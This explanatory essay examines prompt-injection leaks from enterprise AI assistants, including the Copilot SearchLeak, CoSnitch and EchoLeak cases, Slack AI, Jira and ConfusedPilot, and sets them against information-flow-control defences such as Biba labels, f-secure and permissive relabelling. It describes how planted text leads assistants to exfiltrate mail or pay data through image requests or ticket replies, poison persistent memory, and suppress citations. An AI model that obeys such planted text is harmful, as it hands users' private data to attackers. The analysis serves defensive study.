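SearchLeak started with a link to a genuine microsoft.com address. The security company Varonis found that the link could contain text that Copilot's enterprise search treated as the user's question as soon as the user clicked. Copilot did not retrieve this text, because it was in the link itself and not in a mailbox or on a page.

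According to Varonis, whose account the Cloud Security Alliance republished, an attacker could then extract emails, security codes and other content from the victim's mailbox, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive. As in the later ReLeak attack, Bing fetched an image, and the request carried the data out. Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) on 4 June. By 16 June, when WinBuzzer published *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026), Microsoft had fixed the flaw, and there was no public evidence of active exploitation.

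In this kind of attack, the text arrives in the user's place, as in a direct injection, but the user is the victim, as in an indirect one. Several defences against planted pages don't help, including marking retrieved text and training a model to rank the user's messages above it, because the model receives the attacker's text as a user message. The product has to keep track of who wrote the question. One simple remedy would be to put text from a link in the search box and wait for the user to read it and press Enter.

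According to Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* (2026), CoSnitch also used a link, which ran the attacker's request inside the victim's logged-in session with access to whatever services the victim had connected. Breached.company (2026) names Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar, and reports that the company version of Copilot was not affected.

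Microsoft published its advisory on 18 August 2026, about eight months after Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025. It listed the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited. Microsoft credits one person at Varonis, one Microsoft employee and a third person with no stated employer. If they found the flaw independently, an attacker could also have found it during those eight months.

According to PointGuard AI's *CoSnitch Makes Copilot Leak Data and Remember Attackers (CVE-2026-24301)*, a second part of CoSnitch let malicious web content alter Copilot's persistent memory, the information it keeps about a user between conversations. Logging the user out of all sessions did not necessarily remove the planted instructions.

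This possibility is more worrying for a wiki than the link. Suppose Ana's assistant reads the supplier page once and saves something from the contractor's sentence to its memory. Even if Chloe deletes the sentence from the page the next day, the saved text will still be in the assistant's context the next time Ana asks about something else. A flow policy for an assistant with a memory therefore has to treat the memory as a destination and set rules for whose text may go into it.

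Microsoft classifies SearchLeak and CoSnitch under CWE-77, a standard category for command injection, and INCIBE does the same for EchoLeak. The category's full name refers to the failure to neutralise "special elements" in a command, a description that fits language models as badly as NIST's comparison with SQL injection does.

Severity scores are also a poor guide for a company deciding what to worry about. The ReLeak attack through the code interpreter needed no click and affected companies, yet it scores 8.6, lower than the 8.8 for CoSnitch, which needed a click and affected a consumer product.

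### The user could read it, but the sender could not

In all these cases, the user was entitled to the data. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* notes that Microsoft built Copilot to follow strict permission rules, and WinBuzzer describes the SharePoint and OneDrive content at risk in SearchLeak as content the user could access. If Chloe had been attacked this way, the assistant could have fetched the pay bands with her permissions, just as it should when she asks about salaries, and the retrieval would have complied with AC-3. In these attacks, the data then goes to someone who has no right to it, which is the kind of movement AC-4 is meant to control.

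The definition of non-interference for retrieval shows where the mistake was. A system that searches only the pages its audience may read is safe provided that it has the right audience. Copilot searched for one user, but the image address also delivered part of its output to the person who had sent the email. With that person in the audience, the usable store would have been:

D_{Chloe, sender} = D_{Chloe} ∩ D_{sender}

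This store contains little more than the sender's own email. The company can either let Copilot search only this store, which makes Copilot useless, or make sure that the sender is not part of the audience.

Denning's labels lead to the same place. An output based on the pay bands and the email has the label

{Chloe} ∩ {Chloe, sender} = {Chloe}

and a request to the sender's server would give the sender a copy. The sender isn't in the set, so a flow rule would refuse the request, whatever the model made of the email.

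That only works if the system recognises the request as a flow. This is fairly easy when a program opens a network connection. It is harder with an image address, which looks like part of an answer on Chloe's own screen, a permitted destination. It is hardest with the document, because Chloe's label permits saving a file to her own storage, and the leak happened later, when a different program processed the file. The label would have helped only if it had stayed with the file and that program had checked it.

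Willison (2025) attributes EchoLeak to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, but it is hard for a company to decide which one it can do without.

TechRepublic quotes the view of EchoLeak's discoverers that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. Enforced strictly, this rule would certainly have stopped EchoLeak. It would also stop an employee from asking whether a supplier's email matches the company's copy of the contract, which is the kind of task people buy an assistant for.

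Closing exits looks easier. Very few answers about a payment gateway need a picture from an unknown server, so a company would lose little by blocking such pictures. I think this is the right place to start, although somebody has to find and close exits again whenever the assistant gets a new feature. It also does nothing about exits the company wants to keep, such as the supplier page, which Chloe's assistant should be able to edit and the contractor should be able to read.

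### How much "no known exploitation" is worth

The reassurances about these flaws come from sources with very different access to the evidence. Microsoft runs Copilot's servers, so it could have searched its own records before saying that nobody exploited EchoLeak or CoSnitch. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) attributes the statement that ReLeak had no known exploitation to Cato, which can't see what happened inside most companies that use Copilot. For SearchLeak, there is only a lack of public evidence of exploitation.

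Even Microsoft would have struggled to find a careful attacker, because an email arriving, an employee asking a question and a browser loading an image each look normal on their own. Nexo Causal, which covers digital forensics, explains that an investigator would have to match all three to reconstruct the path the data took. Varonis calls this type of weakness extremely difficult for security teams to detect. The statements are decent evidence that there was no large campaign, but they can't rule out a few undetected thefts.

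The bug of January 2026 that let Copilot summarise confidential emails did affect real customers, but it involved no attacker.

### Slack, Jira, Notion and SharePoint

Researchers have also demonstrated leaks in shared workspaces, which resemble wikis more closely than mailboxes do. In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor described one in Slack's AI search. The untrusted text was a message that any workspace member could post in a public channel. When another member asked about something in a private channel, the assistant retrieved both the private message and the untrusted one. It then produced a link with the private information in its address, and clicking the link sent that information outside the workspace. Slack's owner, Salesforce, said it had deployed a patch and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

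The attacker in that case, much like the contractor, was an insider with an ordinary account. PromptArmor also found that the assistant's answer cited the private message but not the attacker's, so a user who checked the citations would have found nothing suspicious.

In June 2025, Cato's researchers demonstrated an attack even closer to Chloe's case, using Atlassian's Jira, a system for tracking work and support requests. An outsider submitted a support ticket. An employee asked a connected assistant to deal with it, and the assistant, working with the employee's permissions, copied internal information into a reply on the same ticket, where the outsider could read it. The attack needed no image or strange web address, because it came in and the information went out through the same ticket. Blocking requests to unknown servers would not have helped, but a rule that compared the information's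 label with the ticket's readers would have.

In September 2025, the firm CodeIntegrity demonstrated a data leak from Notion, which customers often use as a company wiki. In the demonstration, a user asked Notion's agent to summarise a PDF that contained hidden instructions. The agent could read the user's private pages, and it sent data out in the requests it made with its web search tool.

In the Copilot cases, data could leak from SharePoint, but the attacker's text came from elsewhere. The 2024 ConfusedPilot study instead placed the attacker's text in documents in a company's own store, mainly to show that such documents could make Copilot give misleading answers.

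All of these are demonstrations. There appears to be no public report of a real attack in which text planted on a company wiki page caused an assistant to leak data. One likely reason is that email is easier for an attacker. Anyone can email Chloe, but to change the supplier page an attacker needs write access or has to get someone who has it to paste the text in. However, text on the page can reach Ana, Ben and Chloe, while an email usually reaches only the people it was sent to.

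The lack of reports may also be due to underreporting. A company that suffered such a leak might never find out, and would have little reason to publish the details if it did. The page history would show a routine edit by someone with permission to make it, and the assistant's log would show an employee asking a reasonable question.

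## How far a wiki page can be trusted

The contractor has permission to edit the supplier page. The integrity question is whether that permission should also let the contractor influence what Chloe's assistant does.

### Biba's rules

Biba set out the theory in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for a US Air Force project to build a secure shared computer. Earlier work had addressed who may see classified information, and Biba addressed who may change it. One example is a database of transport routes between US states. Many programs can safely read it, but very few should be able to change it, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. A single secrecy level can't express both requirements, so Biba gave every program and file a second level, for integrity.

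The strict version of the policy turns the secrecy rules upside down. If i(s) is the integrity level of a program s and i(o) that of a file or page o, then:

s may read o only if i(s) ≤ i(o)

s may change o only if i(o) ≤ i(s)

The secrecy rules let information move only from less secret places to more secret ones, while Biba's rules let it move only from more trusted places to less trusted ones. Biba's limit also holds for indirect routes. A program is never more trusted than what it reads, and what it writes is never more trusted than the program, so the last page in a chain of copies can't be more trusted than the first. The contractor's sentence could not reach a trusted page by being copied through three others.

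Applied to an assistant, the first rule would stop a trusted assistant from opening the supplier page at all. Biba's milder "low-water mark" policy lets the program read the page but lowers the program's own level:

i(s) after reading = min( i(s), i(o) )

Let level 2 mean trusted and level 1 mean untrusted. Ana's assistant starts at level 2 and stays there after reading the on-call guide, which is also at level 2. After reading the supplier page, which is at level 1, the assistant drops to level 1 and can no longer change anything at level 2, including the guide. Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, apply the same principle to text that a language model reads. Combined data is only as trusted as its least trusted part, so if an assistant appends medical studies from an outside database to a user's own patient notes, the merged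 file is untrusted.

Biba admitted that the low-water mark policy has "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. A program's level can only fall until the program is restarted. An assistant that read an outsider's comment early in a long task could not do anything important for the rest of the task. A third policy, the ring policy, lets a program read anything without lowering its level and relies on the program to check what it reads. An assistant without flow control in effect works this way, with a language model doing the checking.

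### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to its own directory because it kept a file of usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

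The code that wrote the output had been correct until somebody gave the compiler extra permission. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the system and the user, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to supply one for the billing file, not just the file's name. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later formally defined freedom from such attacks and related it to integrity in flow control.

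Chloe's assistant is in a similar position when it uses her authority to act on the contractor's suggestion. Capabilities would help less here than at Tymshare. The assistant needs a capability to read the pay bands so that it can compare supplier and hiring costs, and it may also have one to edit the supplier page. The contractor's sentence doesn't have to supply either capability, because it can affect how the model uses the ones Chloe has already provided.

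David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. This is the low-water mark applied to permissions instead of levels, and it would stop the contractor's sentence from making the assistant open the pay bands. But if the assistant has already read them, it could still copy the figures from its context to the supplier page, because the contractor is allowed to edit that page. Biba's rules also allow this edit, since the page is no more trusted than the assistant. The confidentiality label {Chloe} blocks it, so the company needs both integrity and confidentiality labels.

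### Where the first label comes from

Biba's guarantee holds only if somebody has assigned the integrity levels correctly. Once they are assigned, software can do much of the remaining work. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents, now supports an integrity label on every piece of content. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* explains that any result influenced by an untrusted input is also untrusted. Published work offers several ways to choose the inputs' initial labels.

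The simplest rule is to judge a page by its location. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), which presents an agent design called FIDES, gives the example of a tool that searches a corporate database and returns trusted information, while one that searches the public web returns untrusted information. This example is an illustration, not advice on wikis. The rule is easy to apply because the connector always has the page's location. The supplier page is on the company's wiki, so it is trusted under this rule.

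Wu and colleagues base trust on who wrote the text. Their system keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. It treats outside information as untrusted by default, but each user can choose to trust some sources, such as colleagues at the same company. In one test, the assistant looked for emails about budgets and found two from the user's colleagues and one from an attacker. The system let the planning model read only the colleagues' emails. The contractor isn't a colleague, so this rule makes the contractor's text on the supplier page untrusted, even though the location rule makes it trusted.

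Email suits a rule about people because each message has one sender. A wiki page can have dozens of editors. Costa and colleagues also describe a label that allows for this, the set of people who could have written an item. When two items are combined, the new label is the union of the two sets. If only staff can edit the on-call guide, then:

w(guide) = {Ana, Ben, Chloe}

w(supplier page) = {Ana, Ben, Chloe, contractor}

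w(answer from both) = {Ana, Ben, Chloe, contractor}

Text combined from several pages may have fewer permitted readers than any one of the pages, but its possible writers include everyone who could have written to any of them. A company could let text trigger an action only if all its possible writers are staff. Those writers must include people who have since lost write access. If the company checked only current permissions, the supplier page would become trusted on the day the company closed the contractor's account, even though the sentence would still be there.

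The table applies the three rules to four pieces of text, assuming that the company trusts its staff and nobody else.

| Text | By location | By recorded author | By possible writers | Real source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor's sentence on the supplier page | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | Outsider |
| Ana's paragraph on the supplier page | Trusted | Trusted | Untrusted | Colleague |
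| The contractor's email, pasted into the guide by Ben | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Outsider |
| A thief's edit to the guide from Ben's account | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Outsider |

Judging text by its recorded author gives the best results on the supplier page, but no rule catches the last two cases. Biba noted that blocking indirect threats requires knowing both where information originally came from and the path it took. When Ben pastes an email into the guide, the wiki records only Ben's name, not the sender's.

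### A colleague with a document

So far, the untrustworthy person has been an outsider. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) considers an employee who attacks only by storing a document on the company's shared drive and giving colleagues access to it. The employee doesn't type anything into a colleague's chat, change the model or break into any system.

A test on Microsoft 365 Copilot used a fictional company in which a saleswoman wants to mislead the sales director. A sales report with false figures did not work on its own, because Copilot presented both the false report and the real one, with links, and the director could see that they disagreed. When the false report also contained text addressed to the assistant, Copilot answered from that report and left out the real one. In other versions of the attack, Copilot omitted the citation or refused to discuss the subject.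 The added text worked at the beginning, middle or end of the document.

The experiments measured delays but didn't measure how often the attacks succeeded. With up to 500 ordinary documents on the drive, a planted document changed Copilot's answers within 12 minutes. After the attacker deleted it, Copilot kept using it for about 42 seconds, with a link that no longer worked. These times describe the product in 2024, but they show that the planted document, which is the evidence of the attack, needs to exist only briefly.

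The false figures can last much longer than the saleswoman's report. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe how the director might save Copilot's answer in a new document, which Copilot can later retrieve for someone else. The saleswoman can then delete her report. A system that judges documents by recorded author would now rate the figures as more trustworthy than before, because they come from the director. Biba's rules would prevent this only if the saleswoman's report had a low level and the assistant lowered the new document's level to match. Under both published rules, her report would count as trusted, since it is on a company drive and a colleague wrote it.

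Their proposed mitigations include stricter access control, better management of cached copies and a detector for planted text, such as Microsoft's Prompt Shield, though they expect any detector to make some mistakes. Stricter access control would reduce the number of people who could plant text, but the saleswoman needs to share sales reports. They also propose flow control inside the model, though they knew of no system that monitored flows there as the model ran. They thought the work of managing labels had kept flow control from practical use. Microsoft's 2026 release suggests that the software is now less of an obstacle, but a company still has to decide whether to trust the saleswoman's report.

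### Site, page, chunk or edit

A label can cover the whole wiki or a few words. Biba pointed out that enforcement has to be as fine-grained as the policy, so a system that controls access only to whole files can't enforce a rule about parts of a file. Costa and colleagues let a label cover everything a tool returns, a single field or anything in between. Wu and colleagues check each item separately, since rejecting three budget emails because of one would have kept the assistant from finishing the task.

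One label for the whole wiki is too coarse for the supplier page. It would mark either the contractor's sentence as trusted or the on-call guide as untrusted. A label for each page separates those two but also makes Ana's paragraph untrusted. With a label for each chunk, some of her text might stay trusted, though perhaps not much. The supplier page is split into four overlapping chunks, and an untrusted sentence in an overlap would make two of them untrusted.

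A wiki's history usually records who changed what, so a system can label each edit separately. These finer labels let the assistant use more of the page than a single label would, but they can miss some of the contractor's influence. Suppose Ana writes that staff must not use a certain number in an emergency, and the contractor deletes the word "not". The contractor has reversed the instruction, although Ana wrote every remaining word. A label based on who wrote the surviving words would miss this change, while a label for the whole page would not. The deletion resembles Denning's implicit flow, in which information moves although nobody copies it. It also counts as a modification under Biba's definition, which includes any change that could make a difference to a reader.

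### Endorsement

Ana still needs the phone number, and it may be on a page that is untrusted under every careful rule. Endorsement, the integrity counterpart of declassification, is a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. As with declassification, somebody has to take responsibility for it.

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes GitHub's filter for AI agents, which rates an item's integrity by its author and by whether a project maintainer has endorsed it. The highest of the five levels is for changes merged into the project's main version. The next, "approved", covers content from owners, members and collaborators. Below it are two levels for contributors with less standing or none, and the lowest level is for blocked users. GitHub removes items below the chosen level before they reach the model and logs what it removed.

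The filter also considers location and treats everything in a private repository as approved. If Ana's company kept its supplier notes in a private repository, the contractor's sentence would pass the filter as approved even if nobody had endorsed it. Public repositories use "approved" as their default minimum, but in GitHub's *Example*, a maintenance assistant uses a lower minimum to read problem reports from outsiders. A strict threshold would hide the reports the assistant is meant to handle, much as it would hide the supplier's number from Ana.

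Merging works as an endorsement because a maintainer accepts a particular change. Many wikis publish an edit as soon as somebody saves it, without anyone having to accept it first. If Ben checks the supplier page on Monday, his endorsement shouldn't cover what the contractor adds on Tuesday.

What Ben was checking for also matters. Wu and colleagues distinguish two meanings of trusting a text: believing that it is correct, and believing that it contains nothing that could trigger a malicious action. Their system deals only with the second. Ben might call every number on the page and confirm that it is correct without considering whether an assistant would treat the sentence between them as an instruction. Someone looking only for planted instructions could likewise approve a page with a wrong number.

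Costa and colleagues propose a narrower kind of endorsement, based on how much information an answer can carry. A yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text carries at most one bit, and a choice from eight fixed options carries at most three. A policy may accept such an answer as trusted because it carries too little information to contain an instruction. The contractor can still choose the answer, which hardly matters if the question is whether the page lists a weekend number, but matters a lot if the answer decides whether the assistant wakes an engineer.

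### When the label is wrong

Wutschitz and colleagues warn that labels can be wrong by mistake or because somebody has manipulated them. In their example, an attacker quietly gives a victim access to a document containing false information, and the victim's assistant uses it. Checks on the model's training data can't catch this, because the document arrives later. They suggest listing the documents the system used so that users can check who owns them, though Ana would have to do this at three in the morning. The list would be more reliable if the retrieval program compiled it instead of the model. In the Copilot experiments, planted text could suppress the model's citation, but it could not have changed a list that the model didn't write.

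Rules based on trust in a person in practice apply to that person's account. A thief with Ben's password writes with Ben's integrity level, and the label doesn't show that the writer wasn't Ben. Biba expected people's integrity levels to follow from their security clearances, reasoning that somebody trusted to keep secrets is unlikely to sabotage data. That is reasonable for deliberate sabotage by the clearance holder, but it doesn't cover a stolen account or a colleague who keeps salaries confidential but is careless about what he pastes. Wutschitz and colleagues also suggest giving documents by senior or more trusted users priority in retrieval. This could improve answers, but it would make those users' accounts more valuable to steal.

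Permissions are a weak basis for integrity labels, even when only the rightful owners use their accounts. Biba examined access lists much like a wiki's and concluded that they give only limited protection against improper changes where staff turn over quickly and share a lot of data. Anyone with enough privilege can add another editor, who may then add text that came from someone else. When Chloe lets a second contractor edit the supplier page, she probably wants out-of-date phone numbers corrected, but she also changes how far every assistant should trust the page. A label calculated from the list of editors would reflect that change, but a label set by hand would be out of date until somebody revised it.

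## Carrying labels through the model

Suppose the company has labeled every chunk of its wiki. Ana asks who to call about the gateway. The model reads a trusted chunk of the on-call guide and an untrusted chunk of the supplier page, then writes two sentences that appear in neither. The system now has to choose a label for those sentences.

In an ordinary program, the code shows what depends on what. If a line sets c to a + b, then c gets the join of the labels of a and b, and nothing else in memory matters. A language model contains no such line. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, observe that any input token may influence any output token, and nobody can tell from the model's weights that a particular chunk played no part in a particular sentence. The safe rule is to assume that everything contributed:

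ℓ(answer) = ℓ(c₁) ⊕ ℓ(c₂) ⊕ … ⊕ ℓ(cₙ)

Here c₁ to cₙ are the pieces of the context and ⊕ is Denning's join. One untrusted chunk therefore makes the whole answer untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes label propagation through language models as an open problem and this rule as the only option for now.

*SPA* (2026), a design for agents that remember things between queries, applies the rule to a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but can't call tools. The model's output gets the label

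λ(output) = pc ⊕ λ(x₁) ⊕ … ⊕ λ(xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are its inputs. The extra term, pc, deals with implicit flows. If the system runs the same step once for every supplier listed on the supplier page, the page determines how often the step runs, so each run inherits the page's label even if it never reads the page. Under this rule, nobody can "launder" the contractor's sentence by having a model summarise it.

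A flow rule needs labels that a program outside the model can rely on. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) instead proposes carrying labels inside the model. It points out that standard attention compares what tokens contain and has no term for where they came from. It would give every token one of four origin codes and enforce them inside the network, because an origin signal that the model has only learned may not survive the later layers. This might make a model harder to fool, but it doesn't give an outside program a label it can rely on.

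### What the safe rule costs

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 5% of the wiki's chunks are untrusted and that the search picks chunks independently of one another. The chance that a context of n chunks contains at least one untrusted chunk is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 40% for 10 chunks and 64% for 20. An agent that makes five searches of 10 chunks each, and keeps everything in memory, would end up untrusted 92% of the time.

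Real searches don't pick chunks independently. Questions about suppliers bring up supplier pages, so the assistant would be able to act on Ben's question about holidays more often than the formula suggests, and on Ana's question about the gateway much less often. It would lose the ability to act on the questions for which it needs outside text.

Some of this strictness is justified, because an answer that includes the contractor's phone number does come partly from the contractor. The rest is over-tainting, also called label creep, in which strict labels spread to outputs that the labelled data did not influence. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined open-source programs that insert values, such as a user's question or a retrieved document, into a prompt template. Across 2,103 families of code repositories, a panel of three language models judged that 12% to 14% of the inserted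 values had not reached the output, so the safe rule was right about the large majority. The share that doesn't reach the output is probably higher in RAG, since a search that always returns 10 chunks will often include several that merely resemble the question.

Over-tainting can get worse as tasks get longer. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents working through random tasks of up to 20 tool calls, without using a language model. An agent that handles sensitive data, or merely passes it on, keeps the strict label for the rest of the task. They measured the share of tool calls that introduce the strict label or run under it.

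Gregory and colleagues compared each layout of agents with an ideal one, in which two agents have a direct connection only where one needs the other's results. As tasks got longer, layouts that lacked some of these connections fell further behind the ideal. Across nine layouts, cost and the density of direct connections had a correlation of −0.96. When five agents sent everything through a central coordinator and 4 of the 20 calls were sensitive, the cost was about 5 percentage points higher than in the ideal layout, because data passing through the coordinator left its label there. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. For Ana's company, that would mean having one agent that opens the pay bands and does little else.

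Even the ideal layout didn't remove the problem, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification. Their conclusion doesn't depend on the random tasks that determined the percentages, because when labels can only get stricter, a long enough task will usually end with a strict one.

### How f-secure works around untrusted text

Wu and colleagues accept the safe rule and try to limit the damage by controlling what the planner reads. In their system, f-secure, the planner, a language model, decides each step, a rule-based executor carries it out, and a security monitor sits between them. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to find the gateway supplier's number and put it in a new ticket.

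1. The system loads the label settings for Ana's account, including which outside sources she trusts.
2. The planner writes the first step, a wiki search, in a fixed format with fields for the instruction, the tool, the input and the output.
3. The monitor checks that the step is well formed. If it isn't, the planner has to write it again.
4. The executor runs the search, using only the tool and the data that the step names.
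5. The monitor stores the results with their labels. The planner may read the trusted chunk of the guide, but for the supplier chunk it gets only a reference, in effect "the output of step 1".
6. The planner writes the next step, which tells a separate model to extract the phone number from that output. This second model reads the contractor's text, so the number it returns is untrusted. The planner then writes a step that puts the number in a ticket without having seen it.

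The cycle continues until the planner signals that the task is finished. The contractor's sentence may manipulate the model that extracts the number, but that model can't add a step to the plan.

Wu and colleagues prove a form of non-interference for the plan. Let q be the user's request, π a sequence of steps, and Q₁ and Q₂ two versions of all the information the system could draw on. If Q₁ and Q₂ contain the same trusted information, then

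Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂]

The assistant is equally likely to take any given sequence of steps whether or not the wiki contains the contractor's sentence, though the ticket could still contain a different number. There also seems to be a small gap when a step fails. The planner then writes another, so text that made a tool fail could change the plan. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks that only stop something from working.

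They tested the design against InjecAgent, a benchmark of indirect prompt injections, treating every tool result as untrusted. They measured usefulness separately on three tool-use benchmarks. The table gives results for the basic attacks and for the benchmark that requires several tools to work together.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, ordinary agent | Attacks that succeeded, f-secure | Tasks with correct result, ordinary agent | Tasks with correct result, f-secure |
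|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 0% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28.7% | 0% | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.9% | 0% | 61.9% | 71.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.4% | 0% | 100% | 95.2% |

A stronger version of the attacks also failed every time. These results follow almost directly from the design, because the planner never receives tool results and so can't follow instructions hidden in them. The test mainly confirms that the software does what the proof assumes. Across the four models and three usefulness benchmarks, f-secure matched or beat the ordinary agent in 10 of 12 comparisons. Wu and colleagues credit the fixed format, which may have helped these older models plan. The monitor took less than a thousandth of the time the planner spent writing each step.

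The attacks and the ordinary tasks came from different benchmarks, so the results don't show how useful the assistant remains when most of the information it needs is untrusted. If Ana asks it to do whatever the supplier page recommends, the planner can't read the recommendation. Any summary a model writes from several pages still gets the join of their labels.

### Answering again from fewer pages

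An assistant often retrieves pages it doesn't need. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024; journal version 2025), Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues look for a smaller set of documents that supports nearly the same answer, and give the answer only those documents' labels.

Their algorithm starts from a question x, the retrieved documents C, and the answer y that the model wrote after reading all of them. For a label L′ less strict than the join of the full set, it keeps only the documents that L′ allows:

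C_{L′} = {c ∈ C : ℓ(c) is no stricter than L′}

It then checks how well the model would have predicted the same answer from these documents alone, measured by perplexity. The label passes if

perplexity(y | x, C_{L′}) − perplexity(y | x, C) ≤ λ

where λ is a tolerance chosen in advance. If a label passes, the algorithm tries still less strict ones below it. If it fails, the algorithm gives up on that branch. It returns the least strict labels that passed, of which there may be several, since two sets of permitted readers need not be comparable.

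Searching by label greatly reduces the number of document subsets to try. Fourteen documents have 16,384 subsets, but if the only labels are trusted and untrusted, the only smaller set to try is the trusted documents.

Finally, the system chooses one of the labels that passed, reruns the model on the reduced set, and returns the new answer with that label. It discards the first answer.

Ana's question can illustrate this with invented numbers and λ = 0.2. If the on-call guide also lists the supplier's number, the answer might have a perplexity of 1.3 with both pages and 1.4 with the guide alone. The difference of 0.1 is below λ, so the system answers again from the guide and labels the result trusted. If only the supplier page has the number, the perplexity without that page might be 6, and the answer stays untrusted. The method also works for confidentiality. If Chloe asks for a supplier's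 address and the search also returns the pay bands, answering again without them removes the label {Chloe}.

### What the safety claim depends on

The label is safe because in the second run the model reads only documents that the new label covers, so its safety doesn't depend on the comparison of perplexities. If the comparison wrongly indicates that the supplier page didn't matter, Ana gets a worse answer, perhaps without the phone number, but its label is still right. A badly chosen λ also lowers the answer's quality without making the label unsafe. Siddiqui and colleagues relate this to an older technique called secure multi-execution, which runs a program once for each security level and replaces any input above that level with a dummy value.

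The claim holds only if the labels on the documents are correct, which Siddiqui and colleagues assume, and the system returns the second answer. A developer who skipped the second run to save money and put the new label on the first answer would lose the guarantee. Earlier turns of the conversation also count as documents.

A small implicit flow remains because the untrusted page influences the first answer, which helps determine which label passes. The contractor could therefore affect whether Ana gets a trusted answer, but not the content of that answer. Siddiqui and colleagues mention a version of this attack in which somebody adds distracting text to keep the label from ever improving.

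People can also endorse untrusted text by copying it into a trusted page. If Ana checks the supplier's number and copies it into the guide, the system can answer from the guide and treat the number as trusted, as the company would want. But the system would also treat text as trusted if Ben pasted it into the guide without checking it.

### How often the labels improved

Siddiqui and colleagues built three datasets and ran most of their tests on the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. As a baseline, they asked the model which documents had influenced its answer.

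The first dataset contains invented identity numbers and birth dates, spread over 128 documents that each have a different label. Each question came with 14 documents, and the algorithm had to find all the smallest combinations that contained the answer. It was exactly right on 86% of the questions with either the small or the large model. Asking the model instead gave the exact result on 2% of the questions with the small model and 13% with the large one.

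The second pairs trusted and untrusted news articles on similar subjects, with 3,465 questions that GPT-4 wrote about them. A less strict label was possible for only 647 of them. With a search that found every relevant article, the algorithm improved the label for 57% of these using the small model and 39% using the large one. In about a fifth of the cases where it relaxed the label, it had dropped an article that the reference answer needed. The second run keeps the label correct in those cases, but the user may get a different answer.

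The third dataset is the closest to an assistant that acts. It consists of 40 handwritten conversations in which an agent searches the web, email or a calendar and gets two results. In 20 of them, the trusted result is enough. The algorithm improved the label in 17 of these with the small model and 19 with the large one. The paper's headline figure of more than 85% is based on these results. Asking the model improved the label in 9 with the small model and 16 with the large one. When an improvement was possible, the second answer matched the expected one about as well as the first had.

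So the headline figure covers only the half of the conversations in which a better label existed. With 20 cases, a result of 17 is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%, and the large model's 19 against 16 is a small difference. The better reason to prefer the algorithm is that a model asked about its sources has just read the contractor's sentence, which might contain instructions for its reply.

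For each answer, the model must now also score the alternatives and then write again. Putting the untrusted documents last lets the system reuse most of its earlier computation. Siddiqui and colleagues also note that a system that knows in advance what the answer is for can retrieve only what that use allows, without searching for labels. If Ana asks for a ticket from the start, the assistant could leave out the supplier page. The algorithm is more useful when she decides on the ticket only after reading the answer.

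### Measuring influence inside the model

Other researchers try to keep the original answer and measure what influenced it. Štorek and colleagues make tiny random changes to the vectors that represent a passage and calculate how much the model's next token would reveal about them. If U is the change, τ its variance and Y the next token, their bound is

I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(I_d + τM) + o(τ)

On the left, I(U; Y) is the mutual information, which measures how much Y reveals about U. On the right, I_d is the identity matrix, M measures how strongly changes in each direction affect the model's output probabilities, and o(τ) is an error term that is negligible for small enough changes. In one example, an assistant recommends a job applicant because of an instruction planted in the applicant's CV. The method attributes 82 bits of influence to the planted text and 27 to the employer's own hiring criteria.

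A proof checker has verified the bound, but the bound covers only very small changes around the text the model read. This limit matters most when the model is confident. Suppose the assistant is almost certain that the supplier has a weekend number because the page lists one. A tiny change to the page's vectors hardly affects the answer, so the measured influence is close to zero, yet deleting the line would change the answer from yes to no. Sightline's tests found this weakness. On the most confident fifth of outputs, the method of Štorek and colleagues had an area under the ROC curve of 62% to 75%, where 50% is chance, compared with 91% to 96% for Sightline.

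Sightline uses attention instead. It runs the prompt and the answer through the model once, records how much each part of each layer attended to each input, and uses a trained classifier to decide which inputs the model used. Xu and colleagues prove that an input with no attention path to the output has, to a first approximation, no influence on it. But in practice every input gets at least a little attention, and a small amount doesn't show whether the input influenced the output. They construct a case in which an input gets about two billionths of the attention and still determines the output.

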